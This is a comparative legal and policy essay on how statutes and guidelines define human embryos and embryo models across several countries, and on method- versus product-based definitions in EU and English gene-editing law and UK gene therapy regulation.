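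Of the laws that define an embryo by how it is made, Switzerland's is the plainest. It requires the nuclei of an egg and a sperm to fuse, which never happens in an embryo model. Swedish law is similar, since it refers to research on eggs that have been fertilised or used for cell nuclear replacement. Under either law, a model could match an embryo cell for cell and still not count as one. But Swiss law requires approval for research on human embryonic stem cells, so a blastoid grown from them needs approval, while an identical one grown from reprogrammed skin cells does not.

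The Dutch definition does not mention fertilisation and covers any cell or group of cells that could become a human being. Luijkx and colleagues explain that embryo models still fall outside it, because nobody can ethically test them for that potential in humans and nobody has demonstrated it in another species. Germany and Japan also refer to an embryo's potential to become a human individual, according to Fabbri, Ginoza and colleagues in *Modeling policy development*.

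The reach of a law like the Dutch one could change even if its text stayed the same. If Ding's group succeeds and a mouse model develops into a live mouse, a Dutch prosecutor could argue that a similar human model has the potential to become a human being. Laboratories that had been working lawfully would then have to judge how far the mouse result applied to their own cultures, and might face criminal penalties if they judged wrongly.

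Australia's definition also depends on potential, but its endpoint comes much earlier. Under the wording that Luijkx and colleagues quote, a structure needs only the potential to reach the point where a primitive streak would normally form. A laboratory can observe development to that stage in a dish, without a pregnancy, and compare a model with real embryos along the way. This is the main reason the Australian definition could cover blastoids, as the regulator decided it did, while the Dutch one could not.

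### "Organism" and "embryo"

Congress first attached the Dickey-Wicker Amendment to a spending law in 1996 and has renewed it every year since. It stops the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the country's main funder of medical research, from paying to create human embryos for research, or for research that destroys embryos or knowingly exposes them to more than a small risk. It does not make the work a crime, so a laboratory with private or state money can carry on, and Fabbri and colleagues found no federal limit on how long it may keep an embryo in culture.

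The amendment's definition of an embryo includes any organism derived "by fertilization, parthenogenesis, cloning, or any other means" from human gametes or diploid cells. Parthenogenesis is the development of an egg without sperm. Diploid cells have paired chromosomes, and they include nearly all cells in the body and ordinary pluripotent stem cells. If the method of derivation were the only test, the definition would cover every embryo model made so far, but it would also cover a dish of skin cells, so only the word "organism" can narrow it.

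In 1999 the department's lawyers concluded that embryonic stem cells are not organisms, so the government could fund research on them after somebody else had derived them. A gastruloid without a head or placenta is probably not an organism either. It is much less clear whether a blastoid that contains all three tissues is one, and the amendment gives no test. If a funding agency decided that a model was an organism, it could not pay for researchers to create the model, even if they followed a 14-day limit.

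Canada relies on the same word, with more serious consequences. Its Act forbids creating an embryo in the laboratory except to create a human being or to improve or teach assisted reproduction. If a blastoid is a human organism, a scientist who grows one to study heart defects may be committing a crime. The Act also counts its 14-day limit from "fertilization or creation". This gives a model a starting date, but as the disc-Gastruloid shows, the date may have little to do with how far the model has developed.

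The British definition is the least informative of the six because it is circular. Luijkx and colleagues report that models currently fall outside British embryo law. The Act's reference to an egg supports that view, but the Act says only that "embryo" includes such an egg, so the term may cover other things too. Jackson (2024) writes in *Regulating embryo models in the UK* that scientists increasingly appear able to make entities effectively indistinguishable from embryos. A court could apply the Lords' reasoning about cloned embryos to such an entity and hold that it belongs to the same genus.

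Until then, Britain's 2008 rule about "permitted embryos" also excludes any model that does not count as an embryo. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that British law does not explicitly prohibit transferring a human embryo model into a woman.

### Did broad wording catch too much?

The narrow definitions did not cover embryo models for two reasons. Switzerland and Sweden defined embryos by fertilisation, which biologists no longer need to make an embryo-like structure. The Dutch definition relied on a property that nobody can measure. Only Australia had a definition that did not require fertilisation and set an endpoint that a laboratory could reach.

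Australia's lawmakers last revised that wording in 2006, before human blastoids existed, so they cannot have had blastoids specifically in mind. Fabbri and colleagues nevertheless take the wording's breadth as a sign that lawmakers wanted embryo-like entities, which would include blastoids, to go through similar ethical review.

Gastruloids are a better example of overreach. A gastruloid organises itself along a body axis and imitates the stage that the definition mentions, so a literal reader could easily call it an embryo. The Australian regulator avoids this by reading "organised development" to require an intact conceptus, meaning an embryo together with its supporting tissues, which excludes models that could never form one. The exclusion is sensible, but it depends on the regulator's interpretation, which a scientist could not easily have worked out from the words alone.

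That interpretation brings back some of the difficulty of judging potential. The regulator treats a model that never forms a primitive streak as an embryo if it has the potential to reach the equivalent stage and to develop all the parts of a normal embryo. The Sydney comparison suggests that whether a blastoid counts as an embryo could depend on which kind it is, since one of the four kinds lacked a whole cell type. The disc-Gastruloid is hard to classify for a different reason. It has passed the streak stage and contains several supporting tissues, but it never went through a blastocyst stage and may lack some of the other supporting tissues.

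Broad wording can also catch people who did not intend to make an embryo. The Australian group that discovered iBlastoids had been reprogramming skin cells for another purpose, but under the regulator's reading of the law it had created human embryos. Martinez Arias and colleagues, many of whom make embryo models themselves, argue that no current model should count as an embryo in law. They have an interest in that conclusion, but the Australian case gives them a fair point about licensing, because a laboratory cannot apply for a licence before an experiment unless it knows what the experiment will produce.

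## How regulators responded to embryo models

The Polo Laboratory at Monash University, which had discovered iBlastoids by accident, told the Australian regulator about them on 29 June 2020. The regulator applied its existing definition of an embryo. Elsewhere, scientists proposed a new definition, advisers proposed a separate category for embryo models, professional bodies wrote voluntary rules, and some governments began to revise their statutes.

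### Applying the existing definition

In July 2020 the laboratory agreed to make no more iBlastoids until the Embryo Research Licensing Committee, part of Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), decided whether it needed a licence. In October 2020 the committee concluded that the laboratory did need one, because iBlastoids were human embryos under the 2002 Act. According to NHMRC (2023), the laboratory received its licence on 19 October 2022, about 27 months after it had stopped. The committee had to design a new application form for embryos made without fertilisation, and the laboratory presumably needed time to prepare its case.

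The licence let the research resume. NHMRC's *Licence 309729* (2024), already in its fifth version, allows the laboratory to look for other ways of making iBlastoids and to derive stem cells from them. A second applicant should find the process easier because the form and the precedent now exist.

The committee also had to apply the 14-day limit to structures that develop faster or slower than an embryo. It decided to go by developmental stage instead of days. Under the NHMRC's guidance, an embryo made without fertilisation may develop only as far as an ordinary embryo does in 14 days. For a fast-developing model, this is much stricter than counting days. If the disc-Gastruloid counted as an embryo, an Australian laboratory would have to stop it on about the third day, when its groove appeared. For a slow-developing model, relying on the guidance is legally riskier. The statute forbids developing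 an embryo for more than 14 days, and a regulator's guidance would be a weak defence for a scientist who kept one until day 16.

The Act's definition covers an embryo only until eight weeks of development, and the committee also judges this limit by appearance, which opens a gap. On its test, a structure with features such as organs, limbs or a heartbeat has passed eight weeks and is no longer an embryo, although an ordinary embryo's heart beats well before then. If a model skipped the early stages and grew a beating heart in its second week, this test, taken literally, would put it outside the licensing scheme at the point when people would most want it regulated.

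In 2023 the committee considered a gastruloid made by a method that the biologist Naomi Moris and her colleagues had published. It decided that this gastruloid was not an embryo because it lacked some of the supporting (extraembryonic) tissues. Each decision covers only the model that the committee examined, based on the science at the time, so a laboratory has to ask the committee about its own model to get a firm answer.

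### Redefining the embryo by its potential

Nicolas Rivron, whose group makes blastoids in Vienna, and four colleagues proposed a new legal definition in the journal Cell in August 2023. They defined an embryo as a group of human cells "supported by elements fulfilling extraembryonic and uterine ...", if the cells and these elements together have the potential to form a fetus. The definition would apply regardless of how the cells were made. According to the Progress Educational Trust (PET), it would have excluded every embryo model that existed at the time.

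Nobody may test that potential in a womb, so Rivron and colleagues proposed indirect tests, which they called tipping points. Holm describes two. A human model would pass the first if it developed in the dish as an embryo does, and the second if similar animal models grew into live, fertile animals. No model has passed either test. In *New definition of embryo, embryo models proposed*, Rivron told the biotechnology magazine GEN that even the most complete mouse models had failed to produce newborn mice when researchers transferred them to a womb.

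Holm thinks that both tests could come too late. A laboratory that sees a model developing exactly like an embryo has already made the thing the law was supposed to control. The animal test depends on animal models always being ahead of human ones, and he sees no reason why they must be. A late test is useless if lawmakers want to prevent such a model from ever existing. It seems tolerable if they want laboratories to hold a licence before working with one, since the law would still cover all but the first few experiments.

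His other objection is harder to answer. To test a model's potential, a regulator must know which changes would turn it into a different model. For example, a laboratory could give a model the trophoblast (the future placenta) of a real embryo, which might greatly change what the model could become. Rivron's wording also takes the model's surroundings into account. A blastoid might therefore count as an embryo when attached to womb-lining cells, as in the Vienna group's experiments, but not without them, if those cells worked well enough.

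The bioethicist Insoo Hyun saw that the new definition would exclude some of what everyone now calls embryos. An IVF embryo a few days old would not meet it, because the embryo sits in a dish of liquid with nothing that performs the functions of a womb. "What would these fertilized eggs be in the eyes of the law?" Hyun asked GEN. He worried about disruption to research on donated embryos, including stem cell research. An embryo research law that used the definition might also stop covering most of the research it was meant to regulate.

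A second clause would fix this drafting fault. Australia's Act covers any embryo made by fertilisation, whatever its potential. It also covers structures made in other ways if they have enough potential, so the uncertain test applies only to those structures.

The legal and bioethics scholars De Miguel Beriain, Rueda and Villalba take the opposite approach in *Re-defining the human embryo* and would apply a test of potential to all embryos and embryo models. They object that a fetus is the wrong endpoint, because the law protects embryos for the sake of the people they may become. They would define an embryo as cells with "the inherent capacity to develop into a human being", meaning that the cells could do so in the right environment without any change to their biological programme. Cells without that capacity would be classed as an "embryoid", with its own legal framework. A fertilised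 egg with a fatal mutation would presumably count as an embryoid.

Their best evidence that such a test can work comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union. In a 2011 patent case, the court decided that an unfertilised egg stimulated to divide was a human embryo because it could begin the process of development. The court later required an inherent capacity to develop into a human being, which freed researchers to use such eggs to make cell lines. But that was an easy case, because scientists were fairly sure that these eggs could not develop to birth. They are less sure about embryo models, which makes the test harder to apply.

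A biologist could also try to get around a test of potential by removing a gene that an embryo model needs for late development, then arguing that the model has no potential and so is not an embryo. De Miguel Beriain and colleagues leave open whether the law should allow this.

### A separate category for models

In March 2024, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics set up a working group chaired by the lawyer Emma Cave, which reported the same year. The group did not want Britain to follow Australia. It feared that a scandal might push Parliament or a regulator into treating all models as embryos, which would burden harmless work and do little about the few models that raise real concerns. It thought even the possibility of this might put off investors. It wanted the 1990 Act to distinguish models from embryos for regulatory purposes.

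The group proposed doing this in three stages. Scientists would first strengthen a voluntary code and give its oversight committee more authority. Parliament would then ban anyone from transferring a human embryo model into the reproductive tract of a person or an animal. Finally, Parliament would allow ministers to set up a "regulatory sandbox", a trial scheme in which researchers work under a regulator's supervision without having to meet every regulatory requirement. The regulator would use the trial to learn which models need controlling and on what basis. Britain had done something similar with IVF, when two professional bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority before the HFEA existed.

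The ban on transfer is the part most worth copying. It would close the gap in British law without requiring anyone to know what a model could become. It could cover every kind of model, however simple, because professional guidelines already forbid transfer and the ban would not hinder legitimate research. A licensing law with the same breadth would create a lot of paperwork for researchers growing gastruloids.

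The group found it much harder to say how long a model may grow. It thought an upper limit was desirable but could not yet set one, so it proposed three interim prohibitions. The first would ban growing a model that can feel pain or has awareness. The second would ban growing one to explore gestation outside the body. The third would ban genetically altering a model of a late-stage embryo so that it cannot feel pain and so escapes the first prohibition. Unlike most legal definitions, the third prohibition addresses disabling a regulated capacity in advance.

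Japan has since made embryo models a separate regulatory category. *Balancing flexibility and ethical oversight* (Kamisato and Akutsu, 2026) describes government guidelines that took effect on 1 April 2026, three years after an expert panel decided to take up the question. An ethics committee must review every project on embryo models, and researchers must notify the ministry, but they do not need the government approval required for research on embryos. The guidelines ban transferring the models into a womb. They set no fixed limit on growth, so researchers propose the shortest period that will answer their question, and the committee decides whether it is reasonable. A working group had favoured an upper limit, but the panel dropped the idea because it thought fetus-like models with developed brains were implausible for now.

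Kamisato and Akutsu, who helped design this system, acknowledge that the ethics committees will need expert help to run it. The wording also leaves the most difficult case unresolved. It defines a model as cells that show characteristics of a human embryo "but are not human embryos", and gives the committees no test for when a model has become an embryo.

### When a model becomes a replica

If a model came to match an embryo in every respect, it would make little sense to call it a model. The Nuffield Council thought this was a distant prospect and left it to a future public debate. In 2025, Cave argued that the law should not regulate even a perfect replica as an embryo. Holm objects that no consistent scheme of regulation could treat two indistinguishable things differently.

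In 2023, a council that advises the French biomedicine agency argued that models differ from embryos because people conceive embryos as part of a "parental project", even if they later donate them to research, whereas nobody intends a model to become a child. The Nuffield Council doubted that this would persuade many people in Britain, where scientists with a licence may create embryos purely for research, and pointed out that some conceptions are unintended. Drafters have another reason to avoid relying on intention. Like fertilisation, it is part of a thing's history, but an inspector cannot see it in the dish and may not find it in the records either.

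BMJ's *When embryo-likeness has moral consequences* (2026) suggests a way to narrow the disagreement. It argues that a model that successfully replicates an embryo in the morally relevant sense must have the same moral status, but that different regulatory constraints may still apply to the two. Separate rules would then be acceptable, as long as the rules for replicas could be tightened to match those for embryos. Otherwise, the separate category would again define structures by method, and a structure would get lighter treatment because it was grown from stem cells, however closely it resembled an embryo.

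### Voluntary rules

Cambridge Reproduction, a research network at the University of Cambridge, and PET published the British code of practice in July 2024. Under the code, an oversight committee would review research on embryo models and a register would record it. No law requires anyone to comply. In 2025 the team behind the code was still looking for money to put it into effect, according to PET's *Expanded oversight of embryo model research recommended*. The Nuffield Council supported the code as a proportionate first step but warned that such measures take time to become established and that the penalties for ignoring them may be too weak.

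The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) has more influence, because funders and journal editors also use its guidelines. In 2021 it divided embryo models into two classes. "Integrated" models contained both the embryo's own tissues and the relevant extraembryonic ones, might develop further in a coordinated way, and needed specialised review. "Non-integrated" models reproduced only some parts of the embryo. PET's *Are human embryo models embryos* explains that researchers had to report these, but the oversight body could decide that no further review was necessary. The guidelines prohibited transferring either kind to a womb.

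The ISSCR divided embryo models by whether they contained extraembryonic tissues. It used these tissues as a proxy for a model's capacity to develop further, because an embryo soon dies without a placenta or yolk sac. In 2025 the society reported that laboratories could now efficiently make increasingly complex models without the major extraembryonic tissues. Some models in the lightly regulated class had developed advanced structures. The British code had already called the distinction unhelpful for that reason.

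After a year's work, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) stopped dividing embryo models into separate classes. Its *Guidelines for Stem Cell Research and Clinical Translation* (2025) put them all into one class, and every three-dimensional embryo model now needs appropriate review, a clear scientific rationale and a defined endpoint. Flat cultures and organoids, which imitate single organs, stay exempt. The update also bans ectogenesis, or growing a model to viability outside the body, according to PET's *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis*.

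PET's commentary *Complexity without ethics* argues for keeping integration as a criterion and credits the old framework with clarity and a measure of consensus. Researchers could usually tell which class a model was in, whereas the new guidelines call for oversight "proportionate to the complexity of the model" without specifying how to measure it. But this clarity became less useful once the class with lighter oversight included some of the models that people were worried about.

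The Australian committee relied on a similar proxy when it excluded the gastruloid. The society could abandon its version in a year, but the committee has to justify its reading by the words of a statute, so it may be less able to change it.

### Features for a committee to weigh

Under case-by-case review, each committee has to work out for itself what to look for. *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* (Moris, Martinez Arias and colleagues, 2026) proposes four biological features for committees to consider together.

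The first is developmental stage. Researchers would state which part of development they want to study, where they will stop, and how often they will check whether the model has reached that point. They would need a new review to go further. The stopping point could be the appearance of a certain tissue instead of a set day, because models can skip stages and do not develop at a predictable pace.

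Committees would also ask how far different organs connect. Nerve cells from the retina and the brain's cortex may have little moral importance separately, but joined in a circuit they might process what the eye detects. A beating heart connected to blood vessels might keep a model alive for longer than either would alone. Moris and colleagues want researchers to use a partial model if it will answer the scientific question.

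Their third feature, the potential to reach a fetal stage, depends on both the model and the experiment around it. A model that lacks a placenta would get the same scrutiny as a complete one if the researchers clearly intended to supply what was missing. This answers part of Holm's objection about changing models, because a committee can assess the particular experiment without deciding which type of model it uses.

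The last of the four is the capacity to form working neural circuits. Scientists disagree widely about when a fetus might feel pain. Many say 22 to 24 weeks, when the cortex has connections to the rest of the nervous system, but others point to earlier connections at 12 to 18 weeks. Moris and colleagues want researchers to take active steps to stop well short of any such point unless they have very strong reasons not to. If researchers grew a model in anaesthetic or gave it a genetic "kill switch", a committee would still have to decide how to treat a capacity that was only suppressed.

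They would add scrutiny for features that disturb the public, such as a beating heart, fingers or the beginnings of a face, even if these have no moral importance in themselves. But they do not want public reactions to determine what is allowed.

The framework gives a committee good questions, most of which could go straight into an application form, but it would make a poor legal definition. Moris and colleagues say that no feature should serve as a cut-off and that the features do not form a single scale, so two committees could look at the same model and reach different decisions without either making a mistake. The researchers, several of whom make embryo models, admire the simplicity of Warnock's limit but have nothing as simple to replace it.

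*A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* (2026), a rival proposal, sets fixed limits. It would let ordinary research continue until the neural tube closes, or until limb buds appear together with a set number of somites, the blocks of tissue that later form the spine and muscles. An ordinary embryo reaches that point at about day 28. With stricter oversight, research could continue to the equivalent of day 56, which the proposal places well before the earliest debated threshold for sentience. An inspector could check for limb buds under a microscope, but a partial model may never grow any, so a definition that depends on a few landmarks will be weakest for models that lack them.

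### Legislation that has not arrived

In 2024 the HFEA was exploring the sandbox that the Nuffield Council recommended, which would need changes to the 1990 Act. Embryo models were still outside the law when Luijkx and colleagues reviewed it in 2026. Ministers could act sooner by using their existing power to expand the legal definition of "embryo" to include the models, but this would put them under the full embryo regime, which the Nuffield Council wanted to avoid. Its recent proposal of a 30-day limit for embryos also needs Parliament's approval, and might give Parliament an occasion to deal with models as well.

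France was still awaiting the next update to its bioethics law in October 2026, when Willows (2026) asked in *Embryo research and stem cells in France* what the update might mean for embryo models.

Dutch law has defined an embryo by its potential to become a human being since 2002. De Miguel Beriain and colleagues report that the government was reforming its Embryo Act by early 2024, and that an important reason was that it was hard to know whether a new kind of model had this potential. They nevertheless recommend much the same definition. Luijkx and colleagues still applied the old wording to embryo models in 2026.

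### Comparing the options

| Option | Speed | Certainty for a laboratory | Enforcement | What it tends to miss | What it tends to catch needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the existing definition (Australia) | Decision in about four months, licence two years later | Good once the committee has ruled on that model | Licences and statutory penalties | Advanced models without supporting tissues | Blastoids that could never develop |
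| Redefine by potential (Rivron and colleagues) | Needs a new statute | Poor, since nobody can test potential directly | Hard to prove a breach | Early IVF embryos, and models whose potential nobody has noticed | Little |
| Separate category (Japan, Nuffield Council) | Three years in Japan | Good on transfer, weaker on how long a model may grow | Ethics review and notification in Japan, statute for the proposed British ban | Replicas, if the lighter rules cannot be tightened | Simple models that still need review |
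| Voluntary rules (British code, ISSCR) | About a year to revise | Moderate, since committees may differ | Mainly through funders and journals | Laboratories that need neither | Simple three-dimensional models |
| New legislation (Britain, France, Netherlands) | Unfinished in late 2026 | Good if the wording is clear | Strong | Techniques that appear before the next revision | Depends on the wording |

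The rules that are quickest to change are the hardest to enforce. The ISSCR replaced a failed proxy within about a year, while the Dutch kept using a definition long after they had recognised its problems. But the ISSCR cannot stop a private company that doesn't need its approval, its members' journals or public money. Australia got both a fairly quick decision and real penalties because its Act was already broadly worded and gave a committee authority to apply it, though one laboratory bore the consequences.

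A laboratory that wanted to repeat the disc-Gastruloid experiment would face different requirements depending on which rules applied. In Australia, it would have to consider whether the structure's supporting tissues made it an intact conceptus. If they did, the laboratory could not let the structure reach the equivalent of 21 days. Rivron's definition would almost certainly exclude the structure. In Japan, an ethics committee would review the project and the ministry would receive a notice. The ISSCR's 2021 guidelines would have based the level of review on whether the model was integrated, whereas its 2025 guidelines require a review in any case. The two-tier proposal would allow the experiment, which would end about a week of development before the proposal's limit.

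If I were drafting a law now, I would separate the ban on transfer from the limit on growth, which these schemes keep mixing up. The ban can go into a statute at once, with a very broad definition, because covering too much does no harm there. The limit needs a body that can rule on particular models and revise its tests, and a statutory duty on laboratories to submit their plans to it. The Moris framework could guide that body, but the duty to submit should depend on something a laboratory can recognise before it starts, such as whether it will grow human stem cells into a three-dimensional model of an embryo.

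## Defining by method or by result in gene editing

Like the embryo laws, the European Union's law on genetically modified plants defined its subject by method. But while the embryo laws mostly failed by leaving things out, this one covered too much, imposing heavy controls on some plants whose DNA sequence could be identical to that of plants it exempted.

### Three ways to change a plant's DNA

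Plant breeders depend on mutations, which are changes in DNA. For much of the last century they have produced extra ones through random mutagenesis, which means treating seeds with radiation or chemicals, growing them and keeping the few useful plants. A treated plant may carry hundreds or thousands of mutations, and the breeder usually knows about very few of them.

In transgenesis, a scientist inserts a gene into a plant from a species it could never breed with. Some maize, for example, contains a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to certain insects.

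Gene editing differs from both. In its most common form, CRISPR, a scientist supplies an enzyme that cuts DNA and a short piece of RNA that guides the enzyme to a matching sequence. The cell repairs the cut, often losing or adding a few nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), which can switch a gene off. Radiation could cause the same mutation, but only by chance and along with many others. The finished plant does not have to contain any DNA from another species.

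### The 2001 directive and the 2018 ruling

Directive 2001/18 defines a genetically modified organism as one whose genetic material has been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". Nobody may release or sell such an organism without a risk assessment and official authorisation. Random mutagenesis fits the definition, so the directive exempts "mutagenesis" in an annex. According to the directive's preamble, the exemption is for techniques with a long safety record.

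Gene editing with CRISPR arrived about a decade later. Since it usually works by causing a mutation, a breeder could argue that the exemption covered it. Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and several other groups argued the opposite in a French court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice. The court's adviser, Advocate General Michal Bobek, thought the exemption covered mutagenesis techniques regardless of when they were developed. But on 25 July 2018, in case C-528/16, the judges held that it did not cover those that had appeared, or had mostly developed, after the directive was adopted.

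The House of Lords had read a definition broadly to bring cloned embryos under control, while the Court of Justice kept edited plants under control by reading an exemption narrowly. After the Court of Justice's ruling, a plant's legal status depended on both the method used to make it and the age of that method.

The judges had two reasons that deserve weight. New techniques had no long safety record, and they let breeders produce new varieties much faster and in much greater numbers than random mutagenesis did. Speed is a serious argument for defining by method, because a method can change the total risk even if each product is no more dangerous than before. But it is a stronger argument for monitoring the number of new varieties than for treating two identical plants differently.

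Definitions based on method were hard to enforce. If radiation and CRISPR produce the same altered nucleotide in two wheat plants, a laboratory can detect the alteration but cannot tell what caused it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) cites a 2023 report by the EU's network of testing laboratories, which confirmed that no analytical method can distinguish plants with identical DNA. Transgenic plants are easier to identify, usually by their foreign gene. For many edited plants, an inspector had only the breeder's records, and a breeder in a country that does not regulate editing may have no reason to keep any.

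In 2021 the European Commission concluded that the existing law was not fit for regulating gene-edited plants. The law's burden fell on breeders who reported their methods truthfully.

### The EU's new test

The European Commission proposed a replacement in July 2023, and Parliament and the Council adopted it on 17 June 2026. According to the Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and the Commission must first adopt supporting acts. The old rules apply until that date, so in December 2026 a breeder still needs full authorisation to sell an edited plant.

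The regulation covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which includes most CRISPR editing, or by cisgenesis, which means inserting DNA that breeders could in principle have introduced by crossing. It divides them into two categories. Category 1 plants count as equivalent to conventional ones and are exempt from the legislation on genetically modified organisms. All others are category 2 and remain subject to that legislation, with some adjustments.

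To be equivalent, a plant must satisfy these conditions:

- A targeted mutation may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides, or delete any number.
- No protein-coding sequence may contain more than three such mutations, though mutations in introns and regulatory sequences do not count towards the three.
- DNA added by cisgenesis must be a continuous sequence from the breeders' gene pool. It must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already occurs in that pool.
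- The plant may have no more than 20 modifications in total "per monoploid genome", meaning for each single set of chromosomes.

Tomatoes have two sets of chromosomes, so a tomato plant may have 40 modifications. Bread wheat has six sets and may have 120.

A plant cannot be in category 1 if it tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticide, whatever its DNA looks like. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) describes the change as a move to regulating plants by their final genetic make-up instead of how breeders made them. That description fits the equivalence test, which ignores any DNA that a scientist inserts and later removes, better than it fits the regulation as a whole. According to the preamble, herbicide-tolerant crops can encourage resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique", yet an edited herbicide-tolerant plant needs an authorisation that a conventionally bred one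 does not. The regulation also bars organic farmers from using category 1 plants and requires a label on category 1 seed.

Eligibility for category 1 also depends on method. A plant made by a future technique other than targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis cannot enter the category, even if its genome matches that of a plant already in it. This is a cautious default, like Britain's list of "permitted embryos", but it could recreate the problem of 2018.

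### Why 20?

France's food safety agency, ANSES, objected in 2023 that the Commission's proposal gave no adequate biological justification for its limits on the size and number of modifications. At the time, the proposal allowed up to 20 modifications per plant, regardless of how many chromosome sets the plant had. The European Food Safety Authority replied in 2024 that plants with modifications of these types and numbers already arise through spontaneous mutation or random mutagenesis, so treating category 1 plants as equivalent was scientifically justified.

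That reply shows that 20 is within the range of conventional plants, but not why the limit should be 20 instead of 10 or 200. If the standard is what radiation can do to a seed, 20 is very low.

The number of genetic changes is also a poor guide to their effects. One deletion might raise the level of a natural toxin, while 20 mutations elsewhere might do nothing noticeable. The regulation's rationale is that a conventional plant with the same deletion would pose the same danger, and other laws cover both. For instance, food whose composition has changed significantly needs a risk assessment under the rules on novel foods. Checking whether a plant belongs in category 1 involves no risk assessment. The limit measures only how far a plant departs from conventional ones, although critics sometimes assume it does more.

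### England's test without a number

Under the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023, which applies in England, an organism is "precision bred" if every feature that modern biotechnology has given its genome is stable and could have resulted from traditional processes, such as crossing or random mutagenesis, with or without selection. The Act sets no numerical limit, and herbicide tolerance does not disqualify a plant. Ministers decide whether an organism qualifies, with the help of a scientific advisory committee. The Act covers plants and vertebrate animals, but the detailed rules that came into force in November 2025 cover only plants.

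The word "could" is hard to apply. Geneticists have measured the mutation rate in thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories, at about seven in a billion per nucleotide per generation. To find a mutation at one particular nucleotide, a breeder would need to search about 140 million seeds. Finding mutations at two particular nucleotides in the same seed would take roughly 2 × 10^16 seeds, more than anyone will ever search. But the breeder could find the two mutations in separate plants and cross them, so a generous reader can say that traditional breeding could have produced the pair.

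The English Act takes the more generous approach of testing each feature separately. A tomato with 50 small edits could qualify in England if every edit could have arisen through traditional processes, but it would exceed the EU's limit of 40. The English test avoids an arbitrary number, but breeders have to predict how the committee will judge an unusual edit, while in the EU they can mostly tell whether a plant qualifies by counting its edits.

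Both systems may also apply within the United Kingdom. The *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), from Defra, the British environment department, places the EU regulation within the scope of the Windsor Framework, the agreement that keeps some EU rules on goods in force in Northern Ireland.

### What an equivalence test needs

A drafter who wants to treat a new thing like something the law already covers has to specify what to compare it with, how much difference is acceptable, and how to check it. The same applies to such a test for AI models.

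Whether an edited plant passes can depend on the reference class, the group of plants it is compared with. Both plant laws compare edited plants with conventional ones, including the products of random mutagenesis. If they compared them only with wild plants, far fewer edited plants would pass. The EU's reference class can also grow without an amendment to the law. Its definition of the breeders' gene pool includes DNA from any species that can be crossed with the plant, "including by using advanced techniques such as embryo rescue", in which a laboratory saves a hybrid embryo that would otherwise die. If breeders learn to make wider crosses, more inserted genes become acceptable. The Commission can revise the criteria to reflect scientific progress, but only as far as new evidence justifies it.

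A measure of difference has to keep working when people use the product in ordinary ways. The EU's count has a gap here, because a breeder can cross two category 1 plants that are each close to the limit and select descendants that carry the edits of both. Those descendants stay in category 1 without another check, although a scientist who edited a single plant to the same DNA sequence would have exceeded the limit. A plant's category therefore doesn't depend only on its final DNA sequence. Closing the gap would be awkward, since breeders cross plants constantly and would have to count edits in every new variety.

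To check equivalence, the EU requires a declaration before anyone releases or sells a category 1 plant. The applicant must show that the plant meets the criteria and explain, with evidence, how its modifications relate to the intended traits. National authorities handle requests made before field trials, and the decision moves to EU level if the Commission or another country raises a reasoned objection. If there are no field trials in the EU, the whole procedure takes place at EU level.

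None of this helps an inspector find an edited plant that nobody declared. The campaign group SAFE complained, in AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026), that the regulation creates a category of "invisible and undetectable" plants. Many of these plants were equally undetectable under the directive, though the law then required labels on the food as well as the seed. The new rules reduce the harm from failed detection because they mostly put the lightest requirements on the plants that are hardest to identify. Someone who secretly sells one breaks the law, but the public gets a plant that regulators would have treated as conventional anyway. SAFE's objection about consumer choice remains, since some people care how breeders made their food even if the method doesn't change it.

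### Gene therapy, where companies want the law to cover them

The UK government has only partly accepted a recommendation to regulate products of engineering biology by their properties instead of the technology used to make them. It agreed that rules based solely on the technology could stifle innovation, but thought the products and the existing laws varied too much for a single commitment covering them all. It plans a more limited change of this kind for gene therapy medicines.

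Britain's current definition of gene therapy dates from 2007. A gene therapy must be a biological medicine and contain a "recombinant" nucleic acid, meaning DNA or RNA that scientists have recombined using biological methods. The medicine must act directly through that sequence or its product. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explained in its *Consultation on the regulation of Gene therapy medicinal products* (2026) that a medicine made from chemically synthesised DNA can fall outside this definition even if it is functionally identical to one made from biological DNA. A gene editor made only of protein would also fall outside it.

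The requirement of a direct effect excluded Zalmoxis, a treatment made from a donor's immune cells. Scientists had added a "suicide gene" to the cells so that doctors could kill them if they attacked the patient. Because the gene did not itself treat the disease, regulators classed Zalmoxis as a cell therapy rather than a gene therapy.

Companies generally want their products inside this definition, because gene therapies belong to a class of advanced medicines for which the regulator can adapt its data requirements to each product's risks. The MHRA warned that some medicines left outside the definition might have no clear path to market. A developer that wants its product covered may try to stretch a broad definition, but has no reason to exploit the gaps in a narrow one.

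The wording proposed in May 2026 has two branches. One covers any product that edits a genome "in a sequence specific manner", or that contains cells edited in this way, whatever the editor is made of. The other covers recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids meant to regulate, replace or add a genetic sequence, if they work by being transcribed (copied into RNA) or translated (used to make protein). Vaccines against infectious diseases are excluded. In November the government confirmed that it would drop the requirement of biological origin and add sequence-specific editing, as pharmaphorum's *UK modernises gene therapy definition in regulatory revamp* (2026) reported. Of the consultation's respondents, 83% supported the proposals.

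The MHRA's proposed definition leaves out some products that work like gene therapies. Short RNA drugs that silence genes stay outside because cells do not translate them, and because the agency did not want to impose new duties on products that companies already sell safely under other rules. The agency also proposed to exclude medicines that change a gene's activity for a long time without altering its sequence, though it conceded that these may be "functionally similar" to genome editing. A general equivalence test might have included them. The proposed wording lets a developer classify a product by its mechanism, without first arguing about how similar two effects are.

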